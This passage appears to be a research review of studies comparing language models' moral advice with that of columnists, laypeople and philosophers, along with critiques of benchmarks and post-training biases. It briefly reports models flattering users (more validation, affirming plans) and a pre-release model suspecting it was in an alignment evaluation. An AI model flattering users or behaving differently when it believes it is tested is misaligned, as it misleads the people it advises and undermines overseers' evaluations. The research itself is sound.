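| All | 57% | 50–64% |

The ranges are approximate conversions of the published estimates into percentages. Only the Prolific panel clearly preferred GPT-4. The experts' 55.5 percent was not statistically significant and came from just 11 people, since the other six gave ratings instead. Its range, 34 to 75 percent, is consistent with a solid preference for either Appiah or GPT-4.

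The pilot study found no difference in how valuable 17 experts considered the two kinds of advice. With so few people, that is weak evidence that there is no difference, so Meincke and colleagues overstate the result when they write that it established that experts find the two equally valuable. The experts thought well of the advice in general, giving it an average rating of a little under 5 and rating more than a third of the answers a 6 or a 7.

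### Advice with the author's name on it

Blind ratings don't measure how people judge advice when they know it comes from an AI, as ChatGPT users do. Psychologists have found that people often discount advice because it comes from a machine, even when the machine does as well as a person. This effect, called algorithm aversion, tends to be stronger for moral questions than for numerical ones.

Meincke and colleagues ran a second, preregistered experiment with 642 people, who each saw five of the same 20 letters. One group read only the letters and said whether, in the writer's place, they would rather have advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. A second group read both answers, labeled by source, and chose the more useful one. A third group did the same without the labels.

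| Group | Preferred the human | Preferred the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Saw no advice | 72.6% | 27.4% |
| Saw both answers, labelled | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| Saw both answers, unlabelled | 46.3% | 53.7% |

Meincke and colleagues propose that people become less averse to AI advice once they see how good it is. The 19-point gap between the first two groups fits this explanation, but the two groups answered different questions. Someone can find a chatbot's answer more useful and still want to hear from a human expert, who might listen, ask questions and take some responsibility for the advice. The researchers acknowledge that the change in wording may account for part of the gap. Each group also contained different people, so the experiment did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

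The second and third groups answered the same question about the same texts, so the seven-point gap between them is solid evidence that labels matter, but it is less clear that aversion to machines is the reason. Participants also rated each answer, and the published estimates imply that removing the labels raised GPT-4's average from about 4.90 to 5.05 and lowered Appiah's from about 5.18 to 4.94. The labels therefore seem to have raised Appiah's ratings at least as much as they lowered GPT-4's. Perhaps people think more highly of advice when they know an expert wrote it. The paper's abstract describes the 46.3 percent as a further reduction in aversion, but those participants couldn't have been averse to the author of a text because they didn't know who wrote it.

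For four of the 20 letters, participants who read the AI's answer chose the AI less often than those who had read nothing. These letters were less emotional than most, and included one about moving unattended beach gear and one about paying admission to a Confederate historical site. In these cases Appiah told the letter writer plainly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was abstract. So participants paid some attention to content, and fluent writing alone did not persuade them.

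In an experiment in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), everyone read the same advice, which the researchers attributed either to ChatGPT or to a moral adviser. Among people who followed advice that included an argument, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated its source as less authoritative (2.79 against 3.19 on a scale from 0 to 6) but the advice as more plausible (4.31 against 3.79). One possible reason for the higher plausibility rating is that the comparison covers only people who followed the advice. Someone who doubts the adviser will probably follow only advice that seems convincing, and that alone would raise the average for ChatGPT.

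### Agreement with answers that seem to come from a machine

In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) asked readers to guess whether answers to 60 scenarios came from a person or an AI. The answers came from 30 people and two models of the GPT-3.5 family, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Some scenarios had no moral stakes, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were impersonal dilemmas, like the trolley problem, or personal ones, in which the participant has to do something like push a person off a bridge to save five others. Each answer had a verdict and a justification. Another 230 people, nine out of ten of them in the United Kingdom, read about 45 answers each. They guessed the source of each answer, with a small bonus for every correct guess, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification.

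Participants guessed correctly who had written the answers 64 percent of the time for the set with text-davinci-002 and 71 percent for the set with text-davinci-003. They agreed more with the human answers in scenarios without moral stakes and more with the models' answers in personal dilemmas, though the latter difference was statistically significant only for text-davinci-003. But when Garcia and colleagues sorted the same answers by who participants *believed* had written them, participants agreed less with the answers they attributed to a machine in all three kinds of scenario across the two sets. The one clear exception was the personal dilemmas in the text-davinci-003 set, where the difference was not reliable.

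Garcia and colleagues interpret this as bias in favour of one's own group, in which people treat humans as "us" and machines as "them" and are reluctant to credit a machine with an answer they like. That may be right, but nobody assigned the beliefs at random, so cause and effect could also run the other way. A reader who is disgusted by an answer may decide that only a machine could have written it. The researchers' analysis of the wording is consistent with this. Readers were more likely to disagree with answers that used words for weighing costs and benefits, such as "lives" and "save", and in one of the three sets of answers they also took such words as a sign of AI. The *Ethicist* experiment avoids this problem because the researchers decided who saw the labels, and the labels had a modest effect.

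Participants may also have agreed with text-davinci-003 on the personal dilemmas because they liked its verdicts. The model was less willing than people to endorse sacrificing one person to save others. Because the agreement score averages agreement with the verdict and with the justification, a reader who opposes such sacrifices would give the model a higher score for its verdict, regardless of its justification. The researchers collected these data in spring 2024 and warn that later models write much better justifications. They expect the effect of readers' beliefs to apply to later models better than their other results do, since it depends more on the readers than on the model, but they haven't tested this.

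### What readers reward

Much of the debate over these results is about style. In the test against undergraduates, GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' averaged 324. Aharoni and colleagues chose not to match the lengths exactly, because real chatbots are wordy and they wanted a realistic test. This is a fair reason, but it leaves open how much of GPT-4's lead came from length. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply, attributes the lead to style. In the comparison with Appiah's column, GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than he did. According to The Decoder, this could explain part of its higher ratings but not all of them.

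Meincke and colleagues tried to reduce the influence of GPT-4's usual style by giving it one of Appiah's replies to imitate. Readers still found its advice about as useful as his, which is reasonable evidence that style doesn't fully explain the result. But an imitation can be smoother or warmer than the original, and the researchers accept that participants were judging the advice and its delivery together. One of them, Christian Terwiesch, says in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that an adviser who is skilled at persuasion can also persuade people that the advice is good.

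The GPT-3.5 experiments give mixed evidence on whether the way an answer is written affects agreement. Longer answers and answers without typos made readers suspect a machine, but neither length nor typos had a detectable effect on whether readers agreed. That counts against the idea that people simply reward length. The researchers also had a model rewrite text-davinci-002's answers in one or two short sentences, with an occasional spelling mistake. The rewritten answers had no lead on personal dilemmas, which Garcia and colleagues take as a sign that the quality of the language matters. This evidence is weak because the original answers' lead was not statistically significant, and cutting an answer to under 120 characters removes reasons as well as polished wording.

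Human and AI advice may also serve different purposes. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compares advice from people online with advice from models. People used about five times as much language that pointed towards action as language that validated feelings, while models used roughly four times as much validating language as action language. A reader who finds validation pleasant may rate the model higher for it. But a warm tone is also part of good advice, at least for someone in distress, so it would be wrong to discount its effect entirely. The four letters on which Appiah's clear instructions won suggest that readers want different things for different problems.

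### Copying the columnist

The researchers gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing, so its advice partly reflected his skill. Terwiesch told Scientific American that GPT-4 "had learned to pretend to be Dr. Appiah". Its training data also included many of his earlier columns. GPT-4's tie with Appiah is impressive, but it doesn't show how the model would do when an ordinary user types in a problem without a sample reply. The researchers respond that an earlier study by Howe and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT no sample reply and still found that people preferred its advice to that of several professional columnists, including the one at the *Times*.

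A model's training data might also include the columns it is compared with. Meincke and colleagues point out that the letters in the GPT-4o study partly overlapped in time with that model's training data. They used only letters published after GPT-4's release, so contamination can't explain the tie between GPT-4 and Appiah. Contamination could easily help a model match Appiah by supplying his verdict and reasons. It is less clear how it would help a model outperform him, unless the training data also included readers' criticisms of his answer. So contamination probably isn't the main reason readers preferred GPT-4o.

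Appiah is also just one person, and he writes for a newspaper. His column has to interest many readers who don't have the letter writer's problem, while participants in the second *Ethicist* experiment judged which answer was more useful to the letter writer. A historical aside that pleases newspaper readers may look like a digression to those participants. Appiah also couldn't ask the letter writers questions, as a friend, a priest or a therapist would. The comparison with several columnists makes it less likely that the result depends on Appiah in particular, but columnists all work under much the same limits. These limits don't make the models' advice worse, but "as good as an expert" here means as good as an expert's newspaper column.

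### Who the judges were

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, objects to the judges. He told Scientific American that crowd workers who read quickly might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about carefully, and that their average opinion isn't obviously more reliable than his. Data from the three panels give this objection some support. Meincke and colleagues discarded responses given within 20 seconds of seeing the letter. This removed none of the experts' responses, 3 percent of those from Prolific participants and 15 percent of those from the MBA students, who were volunteers. A response after 25 seconds still counted, although few people can read a letter and two columns of advice in that time.

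The expert panel is the researchers' reply to Marcus. Its members took their time and still did not clearly prefer Appiah, but the panel was too small to show much more than that. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on a related subject. In that study, people who give advice as part of their work, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, judged answers to 50 posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline without knowing who had written each answer. They ranked GPT-4o and GPT-5 above even the most upvoted human reply, and the gap grew when they considered which advice would do the most good in the long run. GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except flattery, so readers don't always prefer a newer model's advice.

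Procrastination isn't a moral dilemma, and the researchers concede that their judges may not technically be experts. Still, these results make it less likely that only careless readers prefer the models. The evidence is also limited because most of it comes from a few rich Western countries. Everyone who judged GPT-4o against Appiah was in the United States, and most of the participants in the GPT-3.5 experiments were in Britain. Scientific American notes that Dillion and colleagues cite evidence that models match the moral views of non-Western populations less well. Readers elsewhere might disagree with both the model's advice and the columnist's.

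### From better ratings to better outcomes

Even careful readers can misjudge advice, because they have to judge it before anyone has tried it. Maier, discussing the GPT-4o study with PsyPost, said that ratings slightly above an expert ethicist's do not make a model's advice sounder. *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, describes experiments with a word search game in which people who got advice from the top scorers did no better than people who got it from low scorers. It also cites an analysis of many studies in which people were more likely to take advice from someone they saw as an expert, whether or not that person was one. The piece adds that people often ask a friend for moral advice partly to feel closer to the friend, which ratings of a text cannot measure.

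People can, however, reject weak arguments. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026) that varied how well an AI system justified its moral advice. Few people adopted the badly justified advice. This result does not show whether people can recognise a well-argued answer that is wrong for their situation.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most of them had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75 percent of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, but that group's well-being was no better than the control group's. The trial had no human advisers, so it can't show whether a person's advice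 would have helped more.

Well-being is also an imperfect measure of moral advice. Someone who follows good advice to confess to an affair or report a friend may be miserable three weeks later. Researchers would need to decide what counts as a good outcome before testing for it, and people disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree about the dilemmas. This is probably one reason the studies with *The Ethicist* measured ratings rather than outcomes, although Meincke and colleagues call for research on what people go on to decide.

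Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, studied a decision with real money at stake. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some decided without advice. The researchers truthfully told those who received advice whether their adviser was an AI or a person.

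Participants rated GPT-5.5 much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, and its advice much more convincing and higher in quality. Each difference was about 0.9 standard deviations or more, even though everyone talking to GPT-5.5 knew it was a machine. This may not conflict with the aversion in the *Ethicist* experiment, because the human alternative was different. The advisers here were strangers from the same survey platform, who wrote about 65 words per conversation, compared with 525 for GPT-5.5. People may well prefer a named or imagined expert to a chatbot, and a chatbot to a random stranger. GPT-5.5 also told people that their plans were fine more often than the human advisers did, and participants noticed this.

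The higher ratings did not lead to different decisions. People gave £25.80 on average after talking to GPT-5.5, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without any advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The experiment could have missed a modest effect, because the data are consistent with people giving anywhere from about £8 less to about £3 more after talking to GPT-5.5 than after talking to a person. The result shows that people can rate one source of advice much higher than another with little or no difference in what they do. It doesn't show that GPT-5.5's advice was bad, because there is no correct amount to give.

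When the advisers suggested an amount, GPT-5.5 proposed £36.70 on average and the human advisers £35.90. But when Maier and colleagues gave the model the donation decision itself, outside any conversation, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. The model's own decision was therefore a poor predictor of its advice, apparently because in the chats it adapted to what each person was inclined to do.

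## Models, laypeople and professional philosophers on the same cases

After testing GPT-4 against undergraduates, Aharoni and colleagues suggested a harder comparison with people trained in ethics. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues compared answers from six models, laypeople and professional philosophers in *Discerning What Matters* (2025). They also split moral thinking into separate tasks, so that a sensible verdict couldn't make up for poor reasons. They presented the study at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

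### Five tasks

Human and model respondents all read a vignette and imagined advising its main character. They listed up to five features of the situation that the character should consider, divided 100 points among those features by importance, and explained why each one mattered. Then they said what the character should do and what else they would want to know before deciding.

In one vignette, a volunteer named Ethan visits a home to see whether it would suit a rescue cat. The three children there are thin, wear threadbare clothes and try to hug him. Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable and tells his boss what he saw, and she tells him not to tell anyone else. The vignette also mentions recent rain, barking dogs and the sound of a train. A good answer would probably identify the signs of neglect and the boss's instruction but leave out the train, give most of the points to the children's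 welfare, and include a question about whether anyone is already helping the family.

### From choices to scores

The models were GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3, all released in 2024 or early 2025. Lay assessors from Prolific read two answers to the same vignette and chose the better one for each of the five tasks, with 590 assessors in the first experiment and 586 in the second. The questions called both writers "participants".

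Kilov and colleagues turned these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which works much like a chess rating. A contender with score a beats one with score b with probability 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), so a gap of 0 gives 50 percent and a gap of 0.4 gives about 60 percent. The researchers used the scores that make the assessors' actual choices most probable. Indirect comparisons also affect these scores. If GPT-4o tends to beat Llama and Llama tends to beat the laypeople, GPT-4o's estimated lead over the laypeople goes up. The researchers fixed the laypeople's score at 0, so a language model with a positive score wrote answers that assessors tended to prefer to the lay ones.

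### Published vignettes and new ones

The first experiment used 12 vignettes from four published collections. One was the case of Heinz, who can't afford the drug that would save his dying wife. No model did significantly worse than laypeople on any task, and each did significantly better on at least one. GPT-4o was ahead on four of the five tasks.

For the second experiment, the researchers started from unpublished stories, so the models couldn't have seen them in training. They had GPT-4o rewrite the stories to remove morally loaded words, and the new versions contain plenty of irrelevant detail. An independent moral philosopher then chose the best 12. This time three of the six models did significantly worse than laypeople at finding the relevant features. The table converts the scores for that task into the chance that assessors would prefer the model's answer to a layperson's.

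| Model | Published vignettes | New vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |

Claude and Gemini also did worse than laypeople at weighting the features. No model differed clearly from laypeople in giving reasons or drawing conclusions, and Gemini was better than they were at noticing missing information.

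The reversal is fairly modest for most of the models, though Kilov and colleagues call it striking. The second experiment included 35 comparisons with laypeople, so one or two results about as strong as DeepSeek's would be expected by chance. Claude's fall from 53 to 41 percent is too large to dismiss as chance.

Kilov and colleagues think the models' scores dropped because published vignettes make the task easier, since their writers have already cut irrelevant detail and chosen words such as "steal" or "lie" that show what matters. That is plausible, but the experiments differed in other ways too. The second set of vignettes was new to the models, a different group of laypeople answered them, and most of the assessors lived in Britain rather than North America. Because every score is relative to the laypeople, better lay answers in the second experiment would have produced the same drop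 even if the models had done just as well as before. A cleaner design would have given the same new stories to the same assessors with and without the irrelevant detail.

### Philosophers who did no better

The 12 philosophers worked in university departments and specialised in moral philosophy, and the researchers used answers from nine of them. Assessors did not clearly prefer the philosophers' answers to the laypeople's on any task. The philosophers did best on conclusions, where assessors would choose their answer over a layperson's about 52 percent of the time. Judging by the precision of the other estimates, the true figure is probably between 49 and 56 percent, so any preference for the philosophers was slight at most.

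Kilov and colleagues conclude that their laypeople reasoned about as well as professional philosophers, but this is hard to know because of how they picked the human answers. For each vignette, the research team, which included several philosophers, collected four to six lay answers and kept what it considered the best, looking for substantive features and persuasive justifications. From the philosophers, it kept the best of three.

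Picking from a larger pool also helps. If answers vary equally within each group, the best of five will average about 1.2 standard deviations above its group's mean, and the best of three about 0.8. That difference could hide a real but moderate advantage for philosophers. The models had no such advantage, because the researchers used each model's first answer. This makes their lead over laypeople in the first experiment more impressive and their deficit in the second less worrying. An ordinary layperson's unselected answer might well have lost to most of the models' answers in both experiments.

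The assessors may also help explain the result. If moral expertise means noticing things that most people miss, then most people may not rate it highly. The assessors also disagreed a lot. In the average comparison of the second experiment, 73 percent of them sided with the majority, which Kilov and colleagues describe as good consistency. But eight people choosing at random would produce an average majority of 64 percent. With assessors this divided, a difference in quality would have only a small effect on the scores. Philosophers may also write in a drier style, and the researchers accept that style could have affected the ratings.

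Moral philosophers may also be no better at judging these cases. The philosopher Peter Singer has argued that they should be, since someone who knows moral concepts and arguments and has time to think ought to reach sound conclusions more often than someone without those advantages. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, reply that even if some people are moral experts, we have no good way to tell who they are. A biopsy can settle a disagreement between two dermatologists about whether a mole is cancerous, but there is no similar test for a disagreement between two moral philosophers about a case. Moral philosophers are also divided on general principles, as well as on cases.

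Schuster and Kilov use MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on practice cases, to illustrate the problem. The program had no way to handle disagreement between trainers, so it could learn from only one ethicist at a time, and whoever picked that ethicist in effect decided who the expert was.

So the tie between philosophers and laypeople is weak evidence against moral expertise. It is better evidence that lay readers don't recognise or don't value such expertise in short written answers. Lay readers also judged a model's moral advice in other studies, including those with the newspaper ethicist. A finding that the model was as good as an expert may mean little if the same readers would rate a good lay answer just as highly.

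### Medical ethicists

Experts seem easier to find in medical ethics, because doctors have professional rules and regulators who enforce them. Daniel Sokol, a medical ethicist and barrister who teaches remedial courses for clinicians in trouble with their regulator, has given his own tests to chatbots.

In *Meet your new medical ethicist*, Sokol (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 43 out of 44 on his honesty test. The median was 41 for 139 fourth-year medical students and 40 for 19 advisers and paralegals at a medical defence organisation. Most clinicians on his course score between 39 and 42. The test has 22 scenarios about truth-telling, and for each one the test-taker picks the best and the worst of several options. Six professors of medical ethics, all also doctors, supplied the answer key.

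In January 2026, Sokol used a newer test on professional boundaries, with 11 scenarios and an answer key from four professors. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 22 out of 22, and DeepSeek v3.2 scored 21 (Sokol, 2026, *Testing AI in real-world medical ethics*). Sokol keeps the scenarios secret, so contamination is unlikely to explain these results.

The scores are impressive, but the median student already gets 93 percent on the honesty test, which leaves little room to tell a good adviser from an average one. Sokol also drops scenarios on which the professors disagree, so the final test, like the ETHICS benchmark, measures whether a model's answers match what experts agree on. One dropped scenario was about a doctor who has mentioned a celebrity patient to a relative and now has to decide how much more to say. All four professors thought it best to say nothing further. For the worst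 option, two chose revealing the name, one chose revealing the name and the condition to a relative who could be trusted, and one chose asking the patient for permission. ChatGPT 5.2 gave the same best option as all four professors, but the same worst option as only one.

An experiment published in *NEJM AI* included contested cases. According to the University of Miami Miller School of Medicine's *Putting AI to the Test*, the researchers gave three cases to ChatGPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Microsoft Copilot, LLaMA 3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and compared the answers with the views of Kenneth Goodman, an experienced ethicist and a co-author of the paper. In one case, a patient refuses robotic surgery, but the surgeon no longer trusts her own skill without the robot. All five models described conventional surgery as a legitimate option. Goodman disagreed and said the patient should get the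 standard treatment or go to another hospital.

The second case was about whether to withdraw care from a dying patient who could no longer make decisions and had not appointed a surrogate. The models suggested leaving the decision to the doctors or an ethics committee. Goodman said only a surrogate could decide, and that the law usually requires the hospital to find one among family and friends. In the third case, four models rejected the idea that a chatbot could act as a patient's surrogate, and the fifth changed the subject. Goodman was more open to it, provided the chatbot reported what the patient would have wanted instead of giving its own opinion.

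The researchers conclude that chatbots can support ethical thinking but can't yet make ethical decisions independently. Three disagreements with one of the paper's authors are weak evidence for this conclusion. The second case is the strongest evidence, because the models apparently overlooked a legal requirement. In the other two cases, Sokol's professors might also have disagreed with Goodman.

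### Predicting verdicts and judging well

Both medical comparisons treat an expert's verdict as the right answer. Kilov and colleagues object to this approach, whether the verdicts come from experts or a crowd. They imagine a system that perfectly predicts how people answer arithmetic questions. It would reproduce people's mistakes, such as the belief that dividing a number always makes it smaller, and nobody would call it good at arithmetic. By the same reasoning, a model that perfectly predicts people's moral verdicts would reproduce their moral mistakes, and nobody should call it good at moral judgment.

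The obvious reply is that we can check answers in arithmetic. Someone who thinks that division always makes a number smaller can discover the mistake by counting how many half-litre bottles fill a six-litre bucket. Morality has no check that everybody accepts, so human judgment may be the only standard available. Kilov himself makes this case in a later paper with Yanik Guyot and colleagues, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026). They call human judgment the "best available proxy" and describe people as generally competent moral reasoners, particularly on clear cases.

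The Condorcet jury theorem offers a mathematical argument for trusting a crowd. If 101 people answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, and they make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. Schuster and Kilov accept that crowds can teach a machine to recognise faces or speech, but deny that this carries over to controversial moral questions. The theorem assumes that a correct answer exists and that people are more likely than not to find it, and both assumptions are part of the dispute when a question is controversial.

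Combining people's verdicts can also produce contradictions. Suppose three people agree that going to the press is justified only if the wrongdoing is serious and no other channel would work. One thinks both conditions hold, another thinks the wrongdoing is serious but another channel would work, and the third thinks no other channel would work but the wrongdoing isn't serious. A majority then thinks each condition holds, yet two of the three think going to the press is unjustified. A model trained to match the majority on every question would learn these contradictory views.

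This is one reason Snoswell and colleagues want researchers to stop looking for a moral ground truth. In their survey of 69 papers from 2020 to 2025, 75 percent scored models against some reference answer, whether from crowd workers or experts. Only 39 percent assessed the quality of a model's reasoning, and 4 percent (three papers) tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. None checked whether the reasons a model gave had actually led to its verdict. They propose reasonableness as an alternative standard. A reasonable adviser stays within the range of acceptable verdicts, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes.

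This describes what people want from an adviser better than agreement with a majority does. But it still relies on a human standard, because somebody has to say which verdicts are acceptable and which reasons are adequate. Kilov's own experiments relied on a vote among lay assessors. The arithmetic analogy does establish that some human judgments are worth more than others. People can find mistakes in their own verdicts without any agreed moral truth, for example when they notice that they treated two similar cases differently or forgot about somebody who would get hurt. A model that matched the verdicts people reach after such checking would be more useful than one that matched their first reactions, but collecting those verdicts is slow and expensive.

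Some philosophers doubt that written answers can show moral competence. Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, argues that this competence is part of social practice, where people form value judgments by dealing with each other's conflicting claims. A good friend or teacher sometimes refuses to go along with an idea, and Richter worries that a flattering chatbot won't. None of the five tasks measures this kind of exchange, because the people in the vignettes don't reply.

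### Testing for the right reasons

A 2026 paper in *Nature* tries to build a research programme on the distinction between verdicts and competence. Haas, Bridgers and Manzini wrote it with eight others, a mix of Google DeepMind researchers and academics. One of them, the philosopher Joshua May, told the UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, that a model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, and is competent if it gives them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. May doesn't think current systems are competent, but he says future ones might be.

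The paper's proposals address ways a model could perform well without being competent. A model might have memorised the standard dilemmas, so the paper recommends that testers invent strange new ones. The model might also guess what the questioner wants to hear. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) describes a test, not involving moral vignettes, in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

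Testers should also change details of a case one at a time, because a competent model should change its answer for some details and not others. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, for instance, but most people would excuse a lie that protects a surprise party, so adding that detail should change the model's answer. Moving the lie from Monday to Tuesday should not. The *Nature* paper adds that the right responses may differ between cultures, a problem that better test design cannot fix.

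In the later study, Kilov and colleagues carried out the second half of this plan on eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The models listed the morally relevant features of 1,000 machine-written cases, once from the plain text and once with added clutter, such as irrelevant details, an unrelated emotional story, or an old chat about something else. The researchers then used software that represents the meaning of a text as a string of numbers to match each feature in one list with the closest feature in the other. They averaged the closeness of these matches into a similarity score with a maximum of 1.

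Average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 across models. Lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. Clutter often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the features were about. A very small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored at or below the level of unrelated cases under some conditions, so the measure can detect failure.

This result is encouraging for the newer models, but it doesn't overturn the earlier one, because the earlier experiment compared models with people and this one compares each model with itself. A model that overlooks the hungry children in Ethan's story both times would score highly, as would one that always gives a generic list of harms, duties and relationships. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that stability alone doesn't show sensitivity. A fuller test would also change something that does matter, as Schröder and colleagues did when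 they turned wrongfully convicted prisoners into rightfully convicted ones. The models were also asked only to name the relevant features, so irrelevant text might still shift their verdicts without changing the features they name.

The researchers left out human participants for practical reasons. Human answers are expensive, and more and more survey participants seem to get theirs from a chatbot. The researchers cite one study in which up to 45 percent of submissions involved chatbots. If any of Kilov's 22 laypeople got their answers this way, some of the "lay" answers in the 2025 study also came from a chatbot.

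### Marking models against philosophers' criteria

Another way to test reasoning is to have experts write down in advance what a good answer should contain. For *MoReBench* (2025), Chiu, Lee and colleagues had experts write 23,018 criteria for 1,000 cases. A typical criterion is that the answer identifies a particular consideration or explains how two considerations interact. Each expert weighted their criteria, and a second expert reviewed the list. A judge model then checks a model's answer against the list. Strong models satisfied about 60 to 75 percent of the criteria, which many readers took as a sign of weak moral reasoning.

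Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the test underrates the models because an essay can't mention everything. They therefore gave the models the same task as the experts, writing the list of criteria. On a sample of 100 cases, Claude Opus 4.6's lists covered 89 percent of the content of the human lists, GPT-5.4's covered 88 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's covered 84 percent. The models' essays on the same cases had scored around 70.

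But much weaker models did almost as well. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered 86 percent, and the even smaller LLaMA 3.2 3B covered 81 percent. If the task measured skill at moral reasoning, one would expect a wider gap between these and the best models of 2026. Perhaps even small models know most of what matters in a dilemma and differ from the best models mainly in how they use that knowledge, which is roughly Zhu and Lazar's view. Or a long list of standard considerations may cover most of what any expert would write.

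Zhu and Lazar also count the considerations that appear only in the models' lists or only in the humans', and find 2.26 times as many in the models'. Most of the difference comes from items about framing, practical steps and admitting uncertainty, and they concede that some of these may not count as moral considerations. For consequences, duties and roles combined, the ratio falls to about 1.1 to 1.

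Their last argument is that some of the human criteria combine several requirements or require a particular line of argument, although the experts were instructed to avoid this. GPT-5.4 flagged criteria that were too narrow and proposed more general wording, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the changes. This altered 44 percent of the criteria and raised the average score of 13 models from 71 to 89.

Some of the original criteria were probably unfair, but it is hard to say how much of the 18-point gain comes from fixing them, because more general criteria are easier to meet and the *MoReBench* instructions asked for criteria specific to each dilemma. After the rewrite, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2, so the revised test barely separates them. Models also helped decide what the test should require. In a later paper, Kilov and Lazar write that using models to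 judge each other's moral sensitivity is like letting students mark each other's homework.

Neither side has a human score for comparison, because nobody has asked philosophers to write essays on these cases and marked the essays against another philosopher's criteria. Zhu and Lazar admit that without this comparison, a score of 60 percent could be better than a person's, worse, or about the same.

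## The same dilemma asked in different words

Researchers can compare a model's verdict with people's only if the model judges a case the same way when the question is reworded. Many models don't. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that models prefer inaction more strongly than people do, and that most of them are also biased towards answering "no", regardless of which choice "no" stands for.

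### Two biases in one dilemma

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* explains the findings with the example of someone who is on an important call when their roommate runs into serious trouble. There are two ways to ask what the person on the call should do.

| Question | "Yes" means | "No" means |
|---|---|---|
| Do you leave the call to help? | Helping | Staying on the call |
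| Do you stay on the call rather than help? | Staying on the call | Helping |

A model shows the yes-no bias when it answers "no" both times, and so recommends first staying on the call and then helping, although the facts are the same.

Omission bias is a preference for inaction even when acting would have better consequences. A model with only this bias would answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, since staying on the call takes no action in either case. Researchers detect this bias by changing which option is the default. If the call hasn't started and the person is already sitting with the roommate, helping requires no new action, so the same model would recommend it.

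The yes-no bias is a mistake on any moral view. Omission bias is more debatable, because many people, including some philosophers, think causing harm is worse than letting it happen, so it helps to know how strong omission bias is in people who answer the same dilemmas.

### Four studies of inaction and "no"

In Cheung and colleagues' first study, a representative US sample of 285 people and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) answered 22 dilemmas. According to PsyPost, 13 were moral dilemmas that set costs and benefits against a moral rule, such as whether to allow a medically assisted suicide. The other nine were collective action problems, which set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought.

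In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a rule, so a simple preference for following rules can't explain the result. In the collective action problems, the models were more altruistic than people, but 404 Media reports that this depended on whether the altruistic option required action. When it did, both people and models chose it about half the time. When it only meant carrying on, such as staying in a hated job that helps many people, people still chose it about half the time, but the models chose it 99.25 percent of the time. Most of the models' extra altruism therefore looks like a preference for inaction.

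The second study, with 474 people, found the omission bias again. It also found that most of the models leaned towards "no", while people did not. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports 490 participants and names GPT-4o as the exception.

The third study used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, with another 491 people. Rewording a question shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average. It shifted the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points, depending on the model, or about two to seven times as much. The 4.6-point average shows that people as a group lean only slightly towards "yes" or "no". Each person might still be fairly inconsistent, which the average would not show because one person's lean towards "yes" cancels out another's towards "no".

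The last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause of the two biases. The version that had only learned to predict text and CENTAUR, the version trained on psychology experiments, showed neither bias. The chat version showed both strongly. This is good evidence that post-training caused the biases in Llama, but it doesn't show that other companies' training has the same effect.

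Maier told PsyPost that the human ratings used in post-training are not enough to detect these biases. A rater who sees one cautious "no" at a time may find each one sensible, and would notice the contradiction only by reading the answers to both questions together.

### Inaction or the word "no"?

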